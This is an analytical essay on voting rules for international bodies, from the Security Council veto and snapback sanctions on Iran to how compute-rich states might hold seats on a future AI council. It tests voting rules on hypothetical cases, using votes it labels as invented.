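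The resolution works as a duty to explain. China gave its reasons in public, and members with no seat on the Council could answer them. But the explanation did not lead to a new vote on the panel, and less than four weeks later China and Russia opposed even holding a meeting on Iran. The president of the Assembly said that the debates cannot replace effective action by the Council.

### Why the permanent members defend the veto

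The sponsors of the Charter argued in 1945 that the permanent members would carry the main responsibility for keeping the peace, so nobody could expect them to act on a serious decision they had opposed. This argument reflected a fear that a majority might commit the UN to a conflict with one of the great powers. Russia has since argued that the veto forces members to seek agreement and stops a temporary majority from using the Council against its opponents.

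The history of sanctions on Iran gives this defence some support. The 2006 sanctions were narrower because they needed Russian and Chinese consent, but both countries then had reason to apply measures they had helped to write. The sanctions that returned in 2025 went further than Russia and China would accept, and both have refused to recognise them. Even formally binding sanctions on Iran lose much of their force if two of its most important partners ignore them.

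The veto is harder to defend when a permanent member uses it to protect an ally than when it prevents a war between great powers. Extending a monitoring panel would not have committed Russia or China to fight. Both countries objected to the sanctions it would have monitored, so their vote was consistent with their legal argument. But that argument depends on their interpretation of a resolution they had supported in 2015, and the veto let them act on it without persuading a court or a majority.

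### Ways round the veto

A treaty body can impose the penalties that it controls. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 without the Security Council's involvement. In November 2023 its Conference went further and recommended that members stop certain chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria. This looked more like a sanction, but it was still a recommendation, and only governments that agreed were likely to follow it.

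Internal penalties can also drive a state out. In June 1994 the IAEA Board suspended most technical assistance to North Korea, which left the Agency within days. A state that gains little from membership has little to lose from such a penalty. The threat is more effective if the organisation controls something that members need and cannot easily get elsewhere.

Drafters can also attach a fixed consequence to a finding, so no second vote is needed. Under the Kyoto Protocol's rules, a developed state that exceeded its emissions limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne over. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the protocol.

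An automatic penalty also makes the finding harder to reach. If the IAEA Board's 2025 finding had automatically suspended nuclear exports to Iran by all members, Russia, which supplies fuel for the Bushehr plant, would have had a commercial reason to fight it. Some of the eleven abstainers might have joined Russia in opposing it. A modest automatic penalty, such as suspending new assistance, would give members less reason to oppose a finding and leave heavier sanctions for a later decision.

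A snapback keeps the benefits of a deal in place while making them easy to withdraw, but it can only restore penalties the Council has already adopted. In 2015 Russia and China accepted the procedure as part of an agreement that lifted sanctions on Iran. They might not accept a similar rule for penalties that do not yet exist, especially after their experience in 2025.

The expiry date of resolution 2231 also affected how the Europeans used the snapback. The 30-day countdown had to end before 18 October, so the three governments would have lost the power to start it after about 18 September. This gave them a reason to act even though Iran had just agreed to resume some cooperation. A rule that let them pause the countdown, or extend the deadline by a fixed period while inspectors tested the agreement, would have reduced that pressure.

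Anyone copying the procedure would also need to close the gaps that China and Russia have exploited. The text should list the states that can trigger it and specify whether a state loses that right by leaving the agreement or breaking it. A court or an independent panel could decide disputes within the 30 days, with a default result if it fails to rule in time. The sanctions committee should return with a temporary chair and an agreed budget, so that opponents cannot stop its work by withholding consensus on appointments. These provisions could not force a permanent member to enforce sanctions, but they would make it harder for that member to claim that the sanctions do not exist.

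## Which states count as compute-rich, and what AI proposals offer them

A council for advanced AI could reserve seats for compute-rich states, meaning those that host, own or control a large share of the computing power (compute) behind advanced AI systems. Compute is easier to measure than whether a state is among the "most advanced" in nuclear technology, a standard that IAEA members never managed to define. But a state's rank depends heavily on which kind of compute the treaty counts. Governments also disagree about whether compute should give a state extra influence, and the newest international AI bodies give compute-rich states none.

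### Four ways to measure compute

Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California and a factory in Taiwan makes it. A Japanese cloud company buys the chip, installs it in a data centre in Saudi Arabia and rents it to a French developer, which uses it to train a model. The United States, Taiwan, Japan, Saudi Arabia and France could each count that chip towards a seat.

The simplest measure is the compute inside a state's borders. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the AI supercomputer performance in its dataset, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset does not cover all AI compute. *Compute Power by Geography* by Visuals for Humans, an unofficial reading of data from the research group Epoch AI, gives the United States 77.6 per cent and China 10.8 per cent across 482 computing clusters.

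The United States is far ahead on either estimate and China is second, so the difficulty starts with the third seat. If all other states share about 10 per cent, at most one of them can have more than 5 per cent, and at most nine can have more than 1 per cent. A 5 per cent cut-off would therefore produce two or three designated seats, and a 1 per cent cut-off between two and eleven. If the treaty instead reserved ten seats, the state in tenth place could have at most 1.25 per cent of the total. One new data centre or a correction to the data could then decide which state gets the tenth seat.

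Ranking states by how much compute their companies own gives a different order. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although its data do not cover every owner. All five are American, so the United States would have at least that share. States that mostly host foreign companies' data centres would rank lower. Saudi Arabia is building AI infrastructure through agreements with American companies, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), a column by the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik. Under this measure, its claim to a seat would depend on who owns the chips.

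Ranking states by chip production changes the order again. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all the compute behind today's AI models comes from chips made by one company in Taiwan. Taiwan would therefore have the strongest claim to a seat awarded for manufacturing. But China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it probably could not join the treaty in its own name.

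A measure based on chip design would favour the United States and hurt China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Because Huawei depends on these chips, the states whose companies make them might also have a claim to seats. Uranium producers once won seats on the IAEA Board with a similar argument.

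Drafters could also count the most advanced ("frontier") models that a state's developers train. The United States and China have almost no competition on this measure. A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, which uses Epoch AI's database of notable models and data last updated in August 2026, shows the two countries with nearly all the estimated training compute for frontier models.

| Measure | Leading states | Who does better | Who does worse |
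| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute hosted | United States, then China | Hosts of foreign companies' data centres | States whose companies build abroad |
| Compute owned by a state's companies | United States | States whose companies build abroad | Hosts of foreign companies' data centres |
| Chips designed | United States | States with strong chip designers | China |
| Chips manufactured | Taiwan | Other links in the supply chain, if counted | States that import their chips |
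| Frontier models trained | United States and China | States whose developers rent compute abroad | States with data centres but no leading developer |

The right measure depends partly on what the treaty regulates. Hosting suits a treaty based on inspections, because inspectors need the host's permission to enter a data centre. Ownership is more relevant if governments have to control what their companies do abroad. Neither measure shows who uses the compute. Pilz and colleagues note that many supercomputers are available through cloud services, so a developer can use one without owning it or being in the same country.

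### Checking the figures

Hosted compute is probably the easiest of these to verify, since data centres are large and stay in one place. Inspectors could count the chips and compare them with purchase records. However, the cluster data measure peak performance (what the hardware could do at full speed), so a government that wanted a seat could fill a building with old or idle chips.

Measuring actual use would prevent this and might also reflect the danger better. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so a state could host a great deal of it without training any frontier model. But inspectors would need to know what each chip was doing, which companies treat as a commercial secret.

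Ownership is easier to manipulate. A company can transfer chips to a subsidiary in another country without moving them. If the treaty credited the subsidiary's state, a government could gain a seat through a few contracts. Crediting the parent company's state would prevent this, though joint ventures and investment funds would still cause disputes.

Counts of models are even more vulnerable to manipulation. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* includes systems whose training took more than 10²³ calculations, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A government could afford to sponsor dozens of models just above that threshold, and each would count as much as a model that took 10²⁶ calculations, a thousand times the threshold.

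Adding up training compute avoids this problem but leaves the question of which state gets the credit. Our World in Data assigns each system to the location of its main organisation. Poleg divides a model equally among the countries involved. Under Poleg's method, a partner in a second country would bring its government half the credit for a model, however little the partner contributed. Both conventions are reasonable for a chart, but governments would have a reason to exploit them if a treaty used them.

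The incentive to cheat also depends on how else the treaty uses the figures. Governments have reason to exaggerate their compute to win a seat, but also to hide it to avoid limits and inspections. If one declaration determined a state's seat, its dues and the sites open to inspectors, a state that exaggerated would have to pay higher dues and open more sites. This would not stop a government with a secret programme from understating its compute, since it might gladly give up the seat.

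### How quickly the order can change

China's share of measured supercomputer performance rose from about 20 per cent in early 2019 to about 40 per cent in early 2022, then fell to 15 per cent by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise was real or came from low data coverage. A council that allocated its seats using these figures in 2022 would have treated China as nearly equal to the United States, though China was a distant second by the same measure three years later.

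Ownership has also shifted, though more steadily. The five American companies' share rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent less than two years later. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers could take a much larger share of global compute within a few years, which would make the difference between ownership and use matter less.

If a treaty fixed the list of compute-rich states when it opened for signature, the list could be out of date before enough states had ratified the treaty. Annual designation, as at the IAEA, would keep the list current, but the lowest-ranked seats might change hands every year because of noise in the data. Averaging the data over three years would reduce the noise but delay recognition of a state whose compute had really grown.

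### An AGI project modelled on Intelsat

Some proposals avoid measuring compute by giving influence to investors. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organisation Forethought, models the project on the satellite organisation Intelsat. Under the proposal, a group of democratic states would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. States would agree to ban frontier training outside the project.

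Every state with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors, and votes would be allocated according to equity. Money is much easier to count than compute, and a state with few data centres could still buy a seat. But if the project cost 100 billion dollars, a seat would cost more than a billion, so most states without compute could not afford one.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Intelsat's own treaty capped its largest member at 40 per cent, so this proposal is considerably more generous to the leading state. If decisions required a simple majority of the weighted vote, the United States could pass them even if every other member voted no, and it would have 100 per cent of the power on the Banzhaf index. If decisions required two-thirds, it would need about another 15 per cent of the votes, and the other members could block a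 decision only if about 70 per cent of their combined votes were cast against it.

Forethought intends this imbalance. In an introduction to the series, it argues that other countries need meaningful influence over relatively few decisions, while the United States would run the project day to day. This arrangement would make American participation more likely and reduce bureaucracy.

A government with 52 per cent of the votes could outvote any partner that objected to its conduct, except on the few shared decisions. This is in tension with another of the proposal's aims, which is to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The proposal also calls for distributed control over compute and over model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. This might restrain the United States more than votes would, since partners could refuse to hand over what they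 held.

The plan is for a joint development project, and its board would mostly run that project. But someone would also have to decide whether a member had trained a frontier model outside it. If the ordinary equity vote applied, the United States could clear itself. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* leaves enforcement to future work, along with membership, voting shares and the sharing of benefits. The later details on seats and equity settle some of these points but do not include a procedure for judging a member.

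### Draft treaties that restrict AI development

A treaty can also encourage states to join by restricting non-members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban the development of AI far more capable than people. Under Article I, only parties could own or operate chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Parties would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent its development in non-member states.

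This gives a government a reason to join that is unrelated to seats. It would work best on states that import their chips, provided that the exporters were parties. It would put less pressure on the United States, because American companies design most of the chips and the country hosts most of the supercomputers. Production in Taiwan would give other parties some leverage over the supply of new chips, but not over chips already installed.

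An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and took some of its principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The councils behind those two treaties fill their seats differently, so a drafter who borrows from both must still choose how to allocate seats.

### China's AI cooperation organisation

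The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, is open to all states. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Sytnik reports that the number of founding states had reached 38 by 12 August. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no G7 or EU member.

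WAICO has a secretariat and a Council in which each member has one vote. The Council seeks consensus but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. Because every member is represented, the Council resembles a plenary more than the IAEA Board and needs no rule for choosing which states get a seat. WAICO had 38 members in August. If all of them voted, a decision would need 26 votes, and 13 members could block it. China has by far the most compute of any member, but it would need twelve others to vote with it to block a decision.

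Sytnik doubts that equal votes mean equal influence over how decisions are prepared. The agreement requires members to consider regional representation when they choose the chair and staff the secretariat, but sets no fixed rotation. It allows voluntary contributions from governments, companies and individuals, and does not limit how much one donor can give. A large donor could therefore shape the organisation's work without winning any votes. The organisation also has no permanent body of independent technical experts to check what the secretariat tells members.

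WAICO's powers are modest. Its work covers only civilian AI, and members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes its priorities as training and other help for developing countries, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so members could later create a smaller committee on compliance, though they would first need obligations specific enough for a state to violate.

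### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent governments. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, with attention to geography and gender, and recommended them to the Assembly.

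The consensus ended when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the United States asked for a recorded vote and strongly objected to the panel. The Assembly approved the list of members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* lists Paraguay as the other vote against and Tunisia and Ukraine as the abstentions. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not take part. The 117 votes in favor were a majority of all members, but 12 short of two-thirds.

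The United States, the state with the most compute, opposed the appointments and was easily outvoted. That was possible because the panel mainly summarises existing research and does not need American permission to publish a report. An inspection body would need access to data centres in the United States, and an Assembly vote could not provide it.

### No AI body with power to find a breach

As of late 2026, no international body devoted to AI appears able to find a state in noncompliance. The UN panel assesses evidence about AI, and WAICO leaves disputes to consultation. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a binding treaty, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It provides for a conference of the parties that can make recommendations on how the treaty applies and help members settle disputes amicably, powers that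 fall well short of declaring a state in breach by vote.

The United States and China announced their own AI dialogue in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. Talks between two governments need no agreement on seats or majorities, and they give no other state a vote.

### Assured influence or an equal say

The main argument for giving compute-rich states assured influence is that it makes them more likely to join. A treaty without the United States would leave out about three-quarters of measured supercomputer performance. WAICO lacks the United States, the other G7 states and the EU states, so its members host less than the remaining quarter. In an article before the 2026 Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador to Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.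 The United States would have one vote among about 39 and would need thirteen allies to block a decision, which is a poor offer for a government that objected even to an advisory panel.

But the promise of influence may not be enough to make a state join. The United States has not joined the International Seabed Authority, even though a seat is reserved for it. A designated seat is also not always necessary. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention without a guaranteed seat on its Executive Council, though their chemical industries make their election likely.

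The case for giving states an equal say rests on who would suffer if something went wrong. A government with no data centres cannot protect its people by regulating its own companies, because the danger may come from a model trained abroad. MIRI's draft makes a similar assumption about risk when it warns that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to create superintelligence even once. If that is right, a state with little compute could cause less danger than one with a lot, but it may have just as much at stake.

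UN Secretary-General António Guterres has made the political argument most prominently. At the launch of WAICO, he said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Newsday reported that after the vote on the UN panel, he said the panel would let states engage "on an equal footing" regardless of their technological capacity, though he was talking about access to scientific knowledge. He did not specify equal votes on a council in either remark, and a plenary of all states would literally give every nation a seat at the table.

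Some governments without much compute may care more about getting it than about voting rules. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at WAICO's first summit called for all countries to have fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models. A treaty could offer such access in return for accepting designated seats. This trade would appeal less to governments that mainly fear an accident or misuse, since cheaper compute would give them no way to hold a compute-rich state accountable for a breach.

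## AI council designs tested on the same two cases

A voting rule that works against a weak state may fail against a strong one, so a design should be tested on both. The hypothetical AI council used here has 30 members, slightly fewer than the IAEA Board. Seven compute-rich states hold designated seats, and the plenary elects the other 23 by region. Inspectors report that two states have trained AI models larger than the treaty allows. State X has little compute and no seat on the council. State Y is one of the seven compute-rich members and votes on its own case.

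All the votes below are invented.

| Yes–no–abstain | Compute-rich members | Regional members | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding against X | 5–1–1 | 14–2–7 | 19–3–8 |
| Finding against Y | 3–4–0 | 15–3–5 | 18–7–5 |

The total for X resembles the IAEA Board's 19–3–11 vote on Iran in June 2025. The regional members vote almost the same way on both states. The compute-rich members mostly support a finding against an outsider but mostly oppose one against a member of their own group.

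### Four rules and their results

The council could use any of these rules:

- (A) Simple majority: a finding needs more yes votes than no votes.
- (B) Full membership: it needs two-thirds of all 30 members, or 20 votes.
- (C) Chamber: it needs two-thirds of the votes cast, but fails if a majority of the compute-rich members vote no.
- (D) Weighted: each member's vote depends on its compute.

Under the weighted rule, the largest state has 75 votes and the second-largest has 15, roughly the American and Chinese shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The other five compute-rich members share 5 votes, and the 23 regional members share another 5. To keep the example simple, each of these two groups casts its 5 votes together, following the majority of its members. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives similar shares, with less than 5 per cent for the EU and 5 per cent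 for everyone else.

| Rule | Finding against X | Finding against Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (A) Simple majority | Passes, 19 to 3 | Passes, 18 to 7 |
| (B) Full membership | Fails by 1 vote | Fails by 2 votes |
| (C) Chamber | Passes | Blocked by 4 of the 7 compute-rich members |
| (D) Weighted, 51 votes needed | Passes if the largest state votes yes | Passes if the largest state votes yes |
| (D) Weighted, 80 votes needed | Passes if the largest state and one other state or group vote yes | Passes if the largest state and one other state or group vote yes |

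Under the weighted rule, the outcome depends on how the largest state votes. If Y is the largest state, the other 29 members have 25 votes between them and cannot pass a finding. If Y is the second-largest and the largest votes yes, the largest state's 75 votes and the regional group's 5 add up to exactly the 80 required. On the Banzhaf index, the largest state has all the voting power when a motion needs 51 votes. When a motion needs 80, the largest state has 70 per cent and the other three voters have 10 per cent each.

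### Wrong findings and missed breaches

Under a simple majority, the council finds both X and Y in breach. Under the full-membership rule it finds neither in breach, and under the chamber rule only X, the state with less compute. The simple majority is therefore right about both states if both broke the treaty, and the full-membership rule is right about both if the inspectors were wrong. In either situation, the chamber rule gets one state wrong, and the mistake favours Y, the state with more compute.

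For a more general comparison, suppose again that each member judges correctly 70 per cent of the time and that members' errors are independent. The table leaves out the chamber's power to block.

| Threshold | Real breach found, all 30 vote | Wrong finding, all 30 vote | Real breach found, 8 abstain | Wrong finding, 8 abstain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority of votes cast | 98% | 0.6% | 96% | 1.4% |
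| Two-thirds of votes cast | 73% | 0.004% | 67% | 0.02% |
| Two-thirds of all members | 73% | 0.004% | 2% | Almost 0 |

When eight members abstain, as in the vote on X, a council that needs two-thirds of the votes cast still finds most real breaches, while one that needs two-thirds of all members finds almost none. Wrong findings would be more common if members relied on a single inspectors' report.

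The weighted rule does badly on both kinds of error. With 51 votes needed, the largest member decides the outcome and the judgement of the other 29 has no effect, so the council is only as accurate as that one member. It finds 70 per cent of real breaches and wrongly finds a breach in 30 per cent of cases where there was none.

The chamber causes more breaches to be missed when the accused has allies in it. Suppose Y and two loyal allies always vote no, and the other four compute-rich members judge the evidence. One mistaken no vote among those four blocks a correct finding, so it passes only 24 per cent of the time (0.7^4). If the rules stop Y from voting, blocking takes two mistakes, and a correct finding passes 65 per cent of the time.

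### Who can block a finding

If all 30 members vote, 15 can defeat a proposal under a simple majority rule, and 11 can defeat it under the full-membership rule. Eleven members did not support the finding against X, eight of whom abstained. Defeating a proposal under the chamber rule also normally takes 11 no votes, but four are enough if they come from compute-rich members.

In this example, excluding Y from the vote lets the finding pass under the chamber rule, by 18 votes to 6. Only three compute-rich members still oppose the finding, and three is not a majority whether their chamber is counted as having six members or seven. Exclusion does not change the result under the full-membership rule, because two-thirds of 29 members still rounds up to 20 votes.

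Under the weighted rule, excluding the largest state gives the same power to the second-largest. If Y is the largest state and the rules remove its 75 votes from the total, 25 remain. The second-largest state has 15 of them, or 60 per cent, so it can decide alone under a 51 per cent threshold and has a veto under an 80 per cent threshold.

The result under the chamber rule also depends on how the rule is worded. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough guide by its own account, describes the Seabed Authority's Council as needing a majority of each chamber. The 1994 Agreement instead lets a decision pass unless a majority in any chamber opposes it. With Y excluded, the compute-rich members split 3–3 on the finding. Neither side has a majority, so the finding passes under the Agreement's wording but would fail under Forethought's.

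### Which states would join

Most of the governments asking for a verification body are not among those with the most compute. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the EU, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on controlling frontier AI. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, the declaration asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed. At the Security Council, the American president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*.

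A simple majority would probably suit most of those signatories, but it gives the United States one vote in 30 on a finding against itself. A leading state would fear a case like the one against Y, because 15 regional members with little compute supply most of the votes. The full-membership rule is safer for the accused and may be easier for cautious governments to accept. But it would do less for states that mainly want protection from others' breaches, since the council could not act against X even with 19 members in favour and 3 against.

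The chamber rule gives a leading state some protection, but only if three other compute-rich members side with it. If the five lower seats went to states such as Japan, South Korea and Germany, the United States could probably find three allies among them. China might not find one, and would then gain little from the chamber. The lower seats could also go to states closer to China or less firmly aligned. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists plans for very large data centres in India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as in South Korea and Canada.

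The weighted rule is the easiest for the largest state to accept and the hardest for the others. In its proposal for an international AGI project, Forethought would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes. To try to make this more acceptable to other states, it would require major decisions, such as releasing model weights, to have two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founders Forethought suggests, the United States would need at least five others to agree. If findings of breach counted as major decisions, the United States could block one alone, and so could any four founders together.

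Another way to attract both leading states is to give each a veto. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the executive council would begin with only the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, including on challenge inspections, so as Article III is worded, either state could block an inspection of itself. The draft compensates by supporting each side's own intelligence gathering. It describes the council as emulating the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and no vetoes. Other states could join some discussions by invitation but could not vote, which is unlikely to satisfy the governments that signed the September declaration.

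Drafters who choose a rule that lets members outvote a leading state should also ask what the vote would achieve. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines chips with built-in mechanisms for verifying or enforcing rules. It points out that these mechanisms could not stop a state that makes its own chips from producing new ones without them, so governments would have to keep renegotiating which chips need them. Even a correct, well-supported finding against such a state may change nothing unless other members are willing to penalize the state.

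### When compute shifts

A shift in compute affects the simple majority and the full-membership rule least, because only the seven designated seats depend on compute. A state can still lose its place quickly. Stanford HAI reports that global AI compute capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a state with 5 per cent of the total that added nothing for a year would fall to about 1.5 per cent.

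Under the chamber rule, a change in one seat can decide a case. If one of the four compute-rich members that opposed the finding against Y lost its seat to a state that supported the finding, the opposition would fall to three and the finding would pass. The accuser might wait for the next set of compute figures, or the accused might try to delay the vote until then. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the chamber's membership for each case on the day the inspectors report.

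The weighted rule is the most sensitive. The next table gives the Banzhaf power of the largest state, the second-largest, the other compute-rich members and the regional members, in that order.

| Votes held | Power if 51 needed | Power if 80 needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75, 15, 5, 5 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% |
| 65, 15, 9, 11 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% |
| 50, 40, 5, 5 | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% |

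In the second row, the regional members have 11 votes, the share that Europe 2031 projects for states outside the United States, China and Europe by the end of the decade. With 80 votes needed, the second-largest state's power triples, although its number of votes has not changed. In the third row, the second-largest state has 40 votes, about China's share in the supercomputer data for early 2022. With 51 votes needed, it has no more power than a group with 5 votes. With 80 needed, the two largest states each have a veto and the other 28 members have no power.

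Drafters could tie the threshold to the largest state's share instead of fixing it at 80. Forethought notes that Intelsat's interim rules did something similar. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, and after 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. In the invented council, a threshold of the largest state's votes plus 5 would keep the states' power at 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent in all three rows, but the largest state would keep its veto until its share fell to 47.5 per cent.

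A weighted rule also needs figures that governments are willing to reveal. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. China could hardly claim votes for these chips, so its official weight would understate its compute.

### Changing one assumption at a time

If one regional member switches from yes to no, neither result changes under any of the three unweighted rules. If a compute-rich member makes the same switch in Y's case, the chamber can again block the finding even with Y excluded, because four of the other six members now oppose it. Y would have to win over three regional members to block the finding without that switch. An accused state would therefore concentrate its lobbying on the chamber.

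Regional votes may not be independent either. In August 2026 Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps on AI, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). If such pressure works, several regional members could switch together. Under a simple majority, the finding against Y would survive five switches from yes to no but not six.

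A larger chamber makes blocking harder. Suppose the treaty designates 11 compute-rich members instead of 7, and four former regional members join the chamber. Blocking then takes six no votes. If the four newcomers support the finding against Y or abstain, it passes even if Y votes. But if two of them oppose it, perhaps because they rent computing power from Y, the chamber blocks it again. The leading states would also have to share their protection with states that have very little compute.

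Separating the thresholds for inspection, finding and penalty has the largest effect of any change. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests increasingly burdensome responses to an ambiguous sign of a breach, from requests for clarification to temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. The table is based on the assumption that each member votes the same way on every step as it did on the finding.

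| Step | Rule | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Goes ahead unless 23 of the 30 members vote to stop it | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Finding | Simple majority, with at least 12 yes votes | Passes | Passes |
| Penalty | Two-thirds of all members | Fails by 1 vote | Fails by 2 votes |

This combination treats the two states alike. Inspectors can examine both, the council can declare both in breach, and the sponsors need one or two more votes before the council can penalise either. If leading states refuse to join without a chamber, the drafters could let the chamber block penalties but not inspections or findings. Y could then escape punishment, but the council could still record its breach.

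Some dangers may require action before a council can vote. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, the head of the technical body could change certain limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. A council could allow an emergency pause at a single data centre on the same terms, which would limit the harm from a mistake.

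### A checklist for drafters

Small errors in wording can matter as much as the choice of rule. Magliveras (2026) found a serious error in WAICO's founding agreement. Two-thirds of the members form a quorum, and decisions need a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. But the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. With three members, two form a quorum, and if one of them abstains, the other can adopt a decision alone.

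Even specialists can miscount the votes needed under such a rule. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and a decision would need 14 votes if everyone present voted, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. Magliveras calculates that 13 would be enough, but that is true only if at least one of the 20 abstains. Requiring a minimum number of yes votes, like the 12 in the table above, would prevent a handful of states from adopting a finding while the rest abstain.

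An AI treaty also needs a way to identify the accused state, because that state loses its vote. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* asks how verifiers could tell whether the cloud provider or the user was to blame when a company in one state broke the rules using chips in another, and whether a government was behind the breach.

Anyone drafting or judging an article on an AI council can check it against the following list.

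| What to check | Sign of a fault |
| --- | --- |
| How the treaty measures compute | Figures for hosting and ownership give the last designated seat to different states |
| Which members the fraction applies to | Two careful readers calculate different requirements from the same attendance |
| The fewest yes votes that can adopt a finding | One or two states could adopt it while the others abstain |
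| The smallest group that can block a finding | The accused and its usual allies are enough |
| How a chamber blocks | The text does not settle a tie within the chamber |
| Whether the accused votes | The rule covers disputes between states but omits cases that inspectors bring |
| Who the accused is | The state that hosts the chips and the state whose company uses them can each blame the other |
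| How seats and weights change | An update needs the consent of the states that would lose from it |
| When a case fixes the chamber's membership | One side could win by waiting for new compute figures |
| Thresholds for each step | An inspection needs as many votes as a penalty |
| What follows a finding | There is no deadline for the next step, or one state can stop it by refusing to appoint an official |
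| Whether the rule is even-handed | The drafters would reject it if the accused were an ally instead of a rival |
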